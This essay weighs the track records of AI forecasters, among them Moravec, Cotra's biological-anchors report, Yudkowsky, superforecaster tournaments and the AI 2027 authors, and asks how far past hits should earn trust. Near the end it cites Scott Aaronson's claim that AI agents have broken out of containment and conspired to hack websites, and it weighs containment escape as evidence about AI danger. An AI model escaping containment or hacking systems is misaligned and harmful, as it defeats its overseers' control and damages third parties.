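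Moravec's forecasts of hardware prices were also good, but they are weaker evidence of insight because anyone who continued the same trend would have got similar figures. Both these forecasts and his claim about computing power came true because the trend continued. If it had stopped in 1995, computing could not have driven AI forward in the way he expected.

Moravec did worst on the route to intelligence. He expected progress to come through robots, whose successive generations he compared to a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He thought work on robots that see and move would eventually combine with the older tradition of programs that reason with symbols. Language models instead learned to write, program and converse without bodies. GPT-5.5 Pro's list includes the possible defence that Moravec may have regarded robotics as only the most practical route, not a necessary one. It also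 suggests that he failed to foresee that text, images and video from the internet could replace physical experience.

Moravec was partly right about the order in which machines would gain abilities. *Moravec's paradox* is that perception and movement, which people find easy, are harder for machines than the reasoning that people find difficult. Robots have lagged behind language models, which fits this very well. But when he ranked human abilities in 1998, he also put social interaction among the last that machines would master, and machines can now hold a conversation far better than they can clean a house.

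That leaves the calculation behind the date, which covered the computing needed to run a mind but not to train one. Yudkowsky, who otherwise criticizes Moravec harshly, thinks no one could have expected him to include training in 1988. At the time, programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, and neural networks stopped working if they had more than about three layers. The idea of a separate training phase that uses millions of times as much computing as running the system came later.

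By a rough calculation, Moravec would have predicted too early a date if he had priced the computation in one human upbringing, instead of one running brain, and assumed the budget of a large company. In 1998 he estimated that a brain performs a hundred trillion operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain would perform about 10²³ operations on the way to adulthood. OpenAI used about that many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was a long way from human-level AI.

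Some of the agreement between Moravec's date and the AI boom is therefore accidental, but not all of it. He expected AI only once a brain's worth of computing was cheap, and when it is cheap, companies can also afford enormous training runs.

Legg's reasoning emphasized training with more than a lifetime's data, which describes modern language models better than anything Moravec wrote. However, Legg gave that account in 2023, after the models had appeared. Reasons recalled afterwards are weaker evidence than reasons published in advance, because forecasters tend to remember the ones that worked.

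### Do comparisons with the brain help to date AI?

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to Moravec's method. He thinks the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but nobody could graph the other two.

Yudkowsky thinks the horizontal line on Moravec's chart should slope downwards, since researchers who know more can build the same mind with less computing power. AGI arrives when the falling line meets the rising one. The brain's computing power is at most one point of interest on the chart, and it doesn't show where the falling line is or how steeply it falls.

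He compares the method to a forecast based on energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is useless, and he thinks they use computation just as differently.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec replies that evolution blindly produced human intelligence with about ten trillion operations a second, so engineers, who can plan, shouldn't find it very hard to do the same with as much computing power. Yudkowsky answers that the same theory implies that supercomputers should already match the vision and agility of spiders.

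Shulman replies that computing has changed more than any other input. Over the history of AI, it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few orders of magnitude. He thinks a good forecast would use computing, research effort and time together, but that a forecaster who can graph only one should choose computing. He also thinks Yudkowsky blurs the difference between saying that computing is not the only cause of progress and saying that it is not the main one.

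Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that no amount of extra hardware would make an early chatbot as good as GPT-3. Fellow alignment researcher Mark Xu answered that more computing improves every algorithm within some range, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. On this view, new ideas are necessary, but they arrive regularly enough that the growth of computing still determines how fast AI improves.

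Christiano objected to the essay's subtitle, *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a method's record can be called bad only in comparison with another method's, and that forecasts like Moravec's had done fairly well against the alternatives. He thought Moravec's view looked more reasonable in hindsight than the one Yudkowsky held ten years after it, which Yudkowsky quotes in the essay. In 1999, aged 19, Yudkowsky had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

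Later measurements partly support both Shulman and Yudkowsky. The computing used to train leading models has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms have roughly tripled the effectiveness of each unit of computing every year, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Scott Alexander cites on Astral Codex Ten. On a logarithmic scale, computing accounts for slightly more than half of the combined growth. Shulman was right that computing is the largest single cause, though Yudkowsky was also right that a forecast misses far too much if it ignores the growth of knowledge.

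The comparison with energy is too strong, because extra computing has improved AI steadily and predictably, while extra energy helps only by powering more computing. But we can't infer from a steady trend how much computing is enough for human-level AI. That estimate needs another basis, and the brain is a questionable one.

Yudkowsky also made a nearer-term prediction in his essay that readers can check. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level one would expect of GPT-4. Models have gone well past that level. Developers have changed their methods since then, notably by letting models reason at length before they answer, so this is not a perfectly clean test of his prediction. The progress still counts against the idea that the methods of 2021 were close to a dead end.

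### Cotra's sound model and late date

Cotra's report, usually called Bio Anchors, forecasts when companies will be able to afford the computing needed to train transformative AI. Cotra started from the 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 and drew on several comparisons with biology to estimate how many transformative AI would require. She then estimated how quickly companies would increase their spending, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the number of operations needed.

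The comparisons varied hugely. The largest was with all the computation that animal brains have performed during evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. Others assumed a network about as large as a brain and varied how far ahead the AI would need to plan, from seconds to years. Cotra weighted all the comparisons and combined them into a single distribution. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier essay on the report, gives the results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

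Alexander returned to the report in 2026 and found that most of it had held up. AI has improved mainly because developers used more computing, as Cotra expected, and she came close on the growth of spending and the fall in prices. Her large error was in algorithms. She assumed that they would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 200 per cent. She expected effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

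Her figure came mostly from one study. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computing by 2019, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like this one but not at transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, sometimes by a factor of ten, and AlexNet's task was an easy one. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of her model than on any other main part.

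Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to AGI as roughly twelve orders of magnitude. If effective computing grows at a constant rate, a simple calculation shows how much the error matters:

| Yearly growth in effective computing | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 22 | 2042 |
| 4.7-fold (the same, with a halving every 16 months) | 18 | 2038 |
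| 10.7-fold (measured) | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's full model is more complicated and gives a later date than the table's first row, but the table shows the source of the error. Even if she had used the AlexNet study without adjusting it, she would have corrected only four of the ten years.

In 2025, John Crox did the calculation properly by putting Epoch's measurements into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and got a date of 2030. Davidson had added to Cotra's model the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The new measurements account for the remaining 13 years. The event hasn't happened yet, so 2030 agrees only with what many people now expect.

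Alexander is unsure what to make of the biological comparisons. AI systems have already passed the shortest planning horizon without becoming transformative, and the longest seems unnecessary, since few human projects need one person to plan for years without a break. But these extremes roughly cancel out, so the model's dates barely change if one keeps only the comparison he finds most plausible, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days. He thinks the method may have worked as intended, or "maybe it was just good luck".

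The date can't show whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky. When effective computing grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of how much computing AI needs moves the date by about one year, and a thousandfold error moves it by about three. Even if Cotra's comparisons were badly wrong, the corrected model would still give a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The faster computing grows, the weaker an accurate date is as evidence that the estimate was right.

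Yudkowsky gives a less charitable explanation for Cotra's original date. He cites Charles Platt's rule of thumb that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. He suggests that the report could reach that figure because inputs such as algorithmic progress were only loosely known. If so, a better estimate of algorithmic progress would only have led her to adjust another input. This is difficult to rule out, and Cotra did adjust the AlexNet figure in the direction that made AI later. But she explained the adjustment openly and had very little other evidence to use, since she knew of only one other paper that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically.

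Yudkowsky also had a good argument that her dates were too late. Thirty years is a long time in a busy field, so either the existing methods would succeed sooner than she expected or researchers would find better ones. Alexander thinks the existing methods did succeed sooner, and he gives Yudkowsky credit for the argument even though the new methods Yudkowsky expected have not appeared.

Writing about two years after Cotra, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for inputs like this one. In the simple calculation above, varying algorithmic progress alone from 30 to 200 per cent would have given dates from 2033 to 2042. Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project".

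### The right reason or the right date?

GPT-5.5 Pro's last question for Moravec is whether he should be considered a failed forecaster or a successful theorist if human-level AI arrives twenty years after 2040 but he was right about what would follow. Cotra's case raises the same problem. Anybody can be lucky with a date, but whether a right reason matters more than a right date depends on how common the reason was.

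Suppose that 60 per cent of skilled forecasters give the right reason, compared with 20 per cent of unskilled ones. Skilled forecasters with the right reason name the right date 70 per cent of the time, and those with the wrong reason do so 20 per cent of the time, which keeps their overall rate at one half. Unskilled forecasters name the right date 15 per cent of the time whatever their reason. The likelihood ratios in favour of skill are:

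| | Right date | Wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Right reason | 14 | 1.1 |
| Wrong reason | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A forecast with the right reason but the wrong date is slightly better evidence of skill than one with the right date but the wrong reason, though neither is much evidence. Getting both right is much stronger evidence than adding the two separately would suggest, because skilled forecasters get the date right by having the right reason.

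Now suppose that half of the unskilled forecasters also give the right reason, because it is widely repeated. The right reason with a wrong date then has a ratio of 0.4, and the wrong reason with a right date has a ratio of 1.1, so the order reverses. "Computing power will keep growing exponentially" was a common reason among people who published dates, so being right about it deserves little credit if the date is wrong. Cotra's reasons were much more specific. She separated spending, prices and algorithms, gave a number for each, and was close on two of them.

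A detailed model is also easier to correct than a bare date. When Cotra's date began to look wrong, Crox could find the faulty input and replace it. If Kurzweil's date is wrong by ten years, it can't be repaired in a comparable way. But being able to correct the model later didn't help people who read the report in 2020 and planned for AI in the 2050s. They had a good explanation of how AI would develop, but their plans assumed it would arrive about twenty years too late.

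If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have named the right year, even though the $1,000 computer he expected to match a brain is still far too slow by his own estimates. Developers made up the difference by spending enormous sums on data centres full of chips. His charts of computing per dollar could not show this spending.

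## How far should a past hit earn trust on the next question?

People who have just had a striking success usually do less well next time, even if they have real ability. This is *regression to the mean*. A striking success tends to combine skill with good luck, and only the skill carries over. The best guess of how someone will do next is therefore somewhere between that person's last result and the average for the group:

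expected next score = group average + f × (past score − group average)

Here f is the share of the variation in scores due to differences in skill rather than luck. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* because it shrinks a person's lead over the group.

Suppose a group of forecasters has an average score of 50 out of 100, and one of them scores 80. If skill accounts for 70 per cent of the variation in scores, we should expect this forecaster to score 71 next time. If it accounts for only 10 per cent, we should expect 53, barely above the group's average.

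The fraction f rises with the number of questions, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. If f is 10 per cent for a single question, it is 69 per cent for the average of twenty unrelated questions of the same kind. A forecaster who leads by 30 points over twenty questions can then be expected to lead by about 21 points next time, but one with the same lead on a single question, such as the year human-level AI would arrive, can be expected to lead by only three.

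This assumes that the next question is of the same kind as the last. If it is about another subject, we also have to multiply the lead by the correlation between skill in the two subjects. With f at 70 per cent and a correlation of 0.2, a lead of 30 points shrinks to about four.

### Superforecasters on AI

Superforecasters are a good test of how well forecasting skill carries over to questions about AI, because luck can't explain much of their record on geopolitics. Most of them earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2 per cent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate for several years.

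In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these were about AI benchmarks. Three covered scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts), and the fourth was when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, and the experts' lead under the logarithmic score.

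| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |

The experts lead by six bits in total, or 64 to 1, if the four outcomes are independent. But all four depended on how fast AI improved in the same few years, so they are much closer to one result than to four. For the Olympiad, Yudkowsky gave 16 per cent and the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent, which puts him 2.8 bits ahead of them. His lead was 1.7 bits when measured against the figure that a forum participant had looked up.

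Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts answering questions in their own fields. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

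Different experts answered the climate questions, so this doesn't show that the AI experts are hopeful about everything. But in both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in one field and less accurate in the other.

The typical member of either group did not beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend. This is mildly encouraging for people who extrapolate, as Moravec did, although the questions covered only the next two or three years.

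### Checking Todd's ranking

Todd's October 2026 comparison ranked superforecasters below AI experts, with the general public near the bottom as well. One of his main examples is FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel about it in mid-2025, when the best score was 19 per cent:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
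|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Actual score | About 40% | 94% by September 2026 | – |

The experts' error for 2025 was modest, and the result was within the range they thought likely. Their forecasts for later dates were much too low. A typical expert gave AI only about a one in four chance of scoring above 93 per cent by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years before that deadline.

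These figures confirm that nearly everyone expected progress to be slower than it was, but they don't support the ranking of the groups. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters and experts made similar predictions for FrontierMath. Across the whole survey, superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than experts did.

By the spring of 2026 the order had partly reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts had.

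Superforecasters' skill at geopolitics did not give them good first estimates of AI progress. It may have helped them change their minds, which is a large part of what made them good at geopolitics. Someone who now ignores superforecasters on AI because of the 2022 results is judging them by forecasts they have since abandoned.

Todd remembers predicting a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but the panel asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so his account needs correcting. If his figure was for 2025, he was off by about eight points instead of more than sixty.

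### Why the boldest group can look best

Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison. He thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader would have done quite well by assuming that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

That is a generous allowance, and Todd chose it after seeing what happened. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. The forum post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* lists this among recent predictions that proved wrong. Allowing 18 months would move the deadline to September 2026, a year after the latest date Amodei gave.

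Even bold revenue forecasts were often too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. The *AI 2027* scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, may turn out too high.

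The forecasters who expected the most AI progress can turn out to be the most accurate without understanding AI. Suppose one group always expects a test score to rise by 10 points a year, another always expects 20, and a third always expects 40. None of them looks at any evidence. If the score rises by 35 points, the third group is closest, and if it rises by 12, the first is. We therefore can't use a single period of fast progress to tell people who saw it coming from people who always expect it. Denrell and Fang found the same weakness in praise for extreme forecasts.

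Todd's explanation of his own errors shows how a reasonable method can underperform in such a period. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often used a form of shrinkage, forecasting roughly halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and people who had assumed it would did better.

A more informative test would compare the accuracy of bold and cautious forecasters across many questions, including some on which progress was slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* comes closest to this. It covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025, most of them early in their careers and much more worried about AI than the average researcher. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

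| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

This group's FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, and closer than the expert panel's, even though the panel answered several months later. But within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly lower than those who expected them later, by an amount that could easily be chance.

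Cotra came third out of the 421. Anyone who had judged her by her median of 2050 for transformative AI would probably have expected her to do poorly. Luck played some part in her result, and the questions covered only one year, but the result still shows how little we can tell about someone's next set of forecasts from a single long-range date.

### How the *AI 2027* authors graded themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, measured how fast AI was progressing relative to their scenario. If something takes 18 months instead of the scenario's 12, the pace is about 67 per cent. In February 2026, they put the overall pace on their numerical predictions at roughly 65 per cent. In July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75 per cent.

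Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The predicted score on SWE-Bench Verified was 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation by October, four months later than the leading companies did in the scenario.

The authors graded their own predictions, and the grade depends on choices they made. Combining the predictions by category gives between 58 and 66 per cent, averaging over the individual predictions gives 75, and taking the median gives 84. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the pace is 104 per cent of a typical path from their original model, but only 66 per cent of the path on their published graph, which contained an error.

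Lifland and Kokotajlo did not pick the most flattering figure for their headline, and they explained the alternatives. Kurzweil, by contrast, gave himself more than twice the success rate that Armstrong's volunteers gave him. But Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that most of their non-numerical predictions were on pace, and those are much easier to grade generously. An outside panel might well disagree about whether, for example, specialised agents had begun to "transform their professions" by mid-2025.

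AI has progressed at 65 or 75 per cent of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, while most other forecasts were too slow. If AI had progressed half as quickly, people would now find the scenario absurd and credit the median expert of 2025 instead.

### Eric Schmidt on mathematics

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is the latest person to receive this kind of praise. Todd names him as one of the few people who predicted AI's recent success in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy".

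Hardly anyone else expected such rapid success. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions chosen in 2000. Todd gave this a 7 per cent chance of happening by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Two months later, AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

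The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is about a 6 per cent chance by the end of 2026. If Schmidt thought the chance was one half, his forecast scores three bits better than the median expert's. This is good evidence that he understood something about AI and mathematics that most experts missed.

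Readers who know of the forecast only because it came true should discount it, though. Schmidt makes many public predictions about AI, and someone looking for a successful forecaster would have noticed whichever one came true. The hit counts for less if an admirer has left out the misses, as with the forecaster who predicted dates for four technologies and was right about one. Schmidt also shares the AI industry's general optimism. Someone writing about mathematics will mention him, but an article about programming is more likely to mention Amodei's failed forecast from four months earlier.

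Schmidt's success still earns him some extra attention on his next prediction about mathematics. It earns him much less on jobs or war, because few of the reasons AI got good at proofs apply there. Developers can train a system to write proofs by having software check millions of attempts and rewarding the correct ones, but they can't train a system to govern a country that way.

### From when AI arrives to what it will do

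The subject changes even more when people move from the date of human-level AI to its consequences. Moravec based his timing on the price of computing, which contains no information about what goals machines will have or whether people will be able to control them. Readers who learn that he was right about computers may still be inclined to believe him when he says that human beings will have to make way for machines.

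The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate people were on the short-term questions in its 2022 tournament with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Choosing the most accurate forecasters therefore wouldn't tell us whether to worry more or less, since they disagree with each other roughly as much as everyone else does. Their skill may still carry over to long-term risks, but this result can't settle that because nobody yet knows which risk estimates are right.

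Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, thinks that recent events should nonetheless change people's minds about the danger. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named warning signs. They might have said they would panic if AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, or if AI solved Millennium Prize problems. He believes that "the wild prophecies have come true" and that people who now ask for different signs are playing a shell game.

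His argument is much better than trusting a forecaster for getting a date right. It relies on signs that sceptics would have accepted in advance, so nobody has to judge any forecaster's skill. But the signs are evidence for different things. An optimist who expected AI to be powerful and obedient would have predicted success in mathematics as confidently as a pessimist who expected it to be powerful and dangerous. The likelihood ratio between their views is therefore 1, and the proofs are no evidence about danger. By contrast, if the pessimist had given agents a 60 per cent chance of escaping from containment and the optimist 20 per cent, an escape would favour the pessimist's view by 3 to 1.

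### How much should people defer to Yudkowsky?

The most detailed argument about trusting an early AI forecaster concerns Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn that AI could kill everyone. By 2022 he thought it almost certainly would. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than the estimate of any other intelligent person who had thought about it at length.

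Garfinkel gave six examples of what he saw as a habit of dramatic overconfidence:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the likely result.
- In 2001 he thought his own small team would build AI that surpassed humans, probably by about 2008 or 2010.
- In a debate with Hanson in 2008, he expected a small team with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough, after which its AI would improve itself and transform the world.
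- By the early 2010s he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 per cent, although his arguments still had large gaps.
- He later relied heavily on theorems about rational choice that, in Garfinkel's view, reveal little about how real AI systems will behave.
- He had never publicly taken this record into account.

Only the first two predictions had clearly failed by 2022. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first, and Garfinkel admitted that this might make it an unfair example. He also called the whole list cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky.

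That admission matters because Garfinkel's list of misses is as one-sided as an admirer's list of hits. Garfinkel hoped to balance the praise that Yudkowsky already received, but combining two biased samples doesn't produce a fair one. He later conceded that he had not argued properly for his overall conclusion, but maintained that the examples showed a bias towards drama and overconfidence.

In the replies, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected that doing original work leads to a mixed record, and that people with better records have mostly avoided making large claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and then give Yudkowsky's general outlook more weight than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel answered that a person can be unusually original without being unusually good at estimating probabilities. Both points seem right. An original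 thinker is a good guide to which dangers deserve study, but dividing a budget among those dangers also requires good estimates of their probabilities.

Ngo thought that the exact probabilities rarely change a decision. He supposed that Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind his research and that everyone else gives them 10 per cent. If we cut his figure in half for overconfidence and give it 30 per cent of the weight, the combined probability is

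0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

Funding the research then looks about twice as valuable as it would without deferring to him, and Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the differences can be enormous. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000.

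Shah's example has an extreme result because it assumes complete deference. If we instead give Yudkowsky's estimate of 99.99 per cent a weight of 30 per cent, and an estimate of 50 per cent the remaining 70, the chance that humanity survives AI falls from 50 to 35 per cent, so pandemic prevention loses less than a third of its value. An extreme estimate dominates a decision only when people trust the forecaster almost completely, and no forecaster's record on AI is good enough to justify that much trust.

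Yudkowsky was right that large advances in AI were coming but seems to have been wrong about how they would happen, which is another reason not to carry credit over from his timelines to his estimate of the danger. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson points out that Yudkowsky seems to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, whereas progress came from making neural networks larger. Yudkowsky's early arguments about danger relied partly on a sudden breakthrough in a basement, which would leave nobody time to react. This error doesn't affect the arguments that don't depend on such a breakthrough, but readers have to assess those separately.

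### The dispute of December 2025

The argument over credit resumed in December 2025, this time over funding. Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, of having used its grants and reputation before ChatGPT appeared to support the mistaken views that AI was probably more than thirty years away and that it had less than a 10 per cent chance of ruining humanity.

People who knew the organisation disputed this. One said many of its staff had expected AI sooner or thought it more dangerous, and that most of its spending on AI safety was aimed at those possibilities. Another, who had helped build Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates, said the basic version existed by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT.

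They also disagreed about the standard of comparison. Cotra's report looked slow next to Yudkowsky's predictions, but it had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Two years after the report, superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest run of 2050 to cost only $300 million. A funder who relied on them would have been far less prepared than one who relied on Cotra. Another participant added that prominent people had predicted AGI by 2027, and that if those predictions prove much too early, Cotra will deserve credit for having resisted them.

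Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that a funder who regards AI as distant and probably safe tends to pay for papers that do more harm than good. He may be right, but his record on timelines is poor evidence that he is. To test the complaint, someone would have to read the papers and find out what became of the research.
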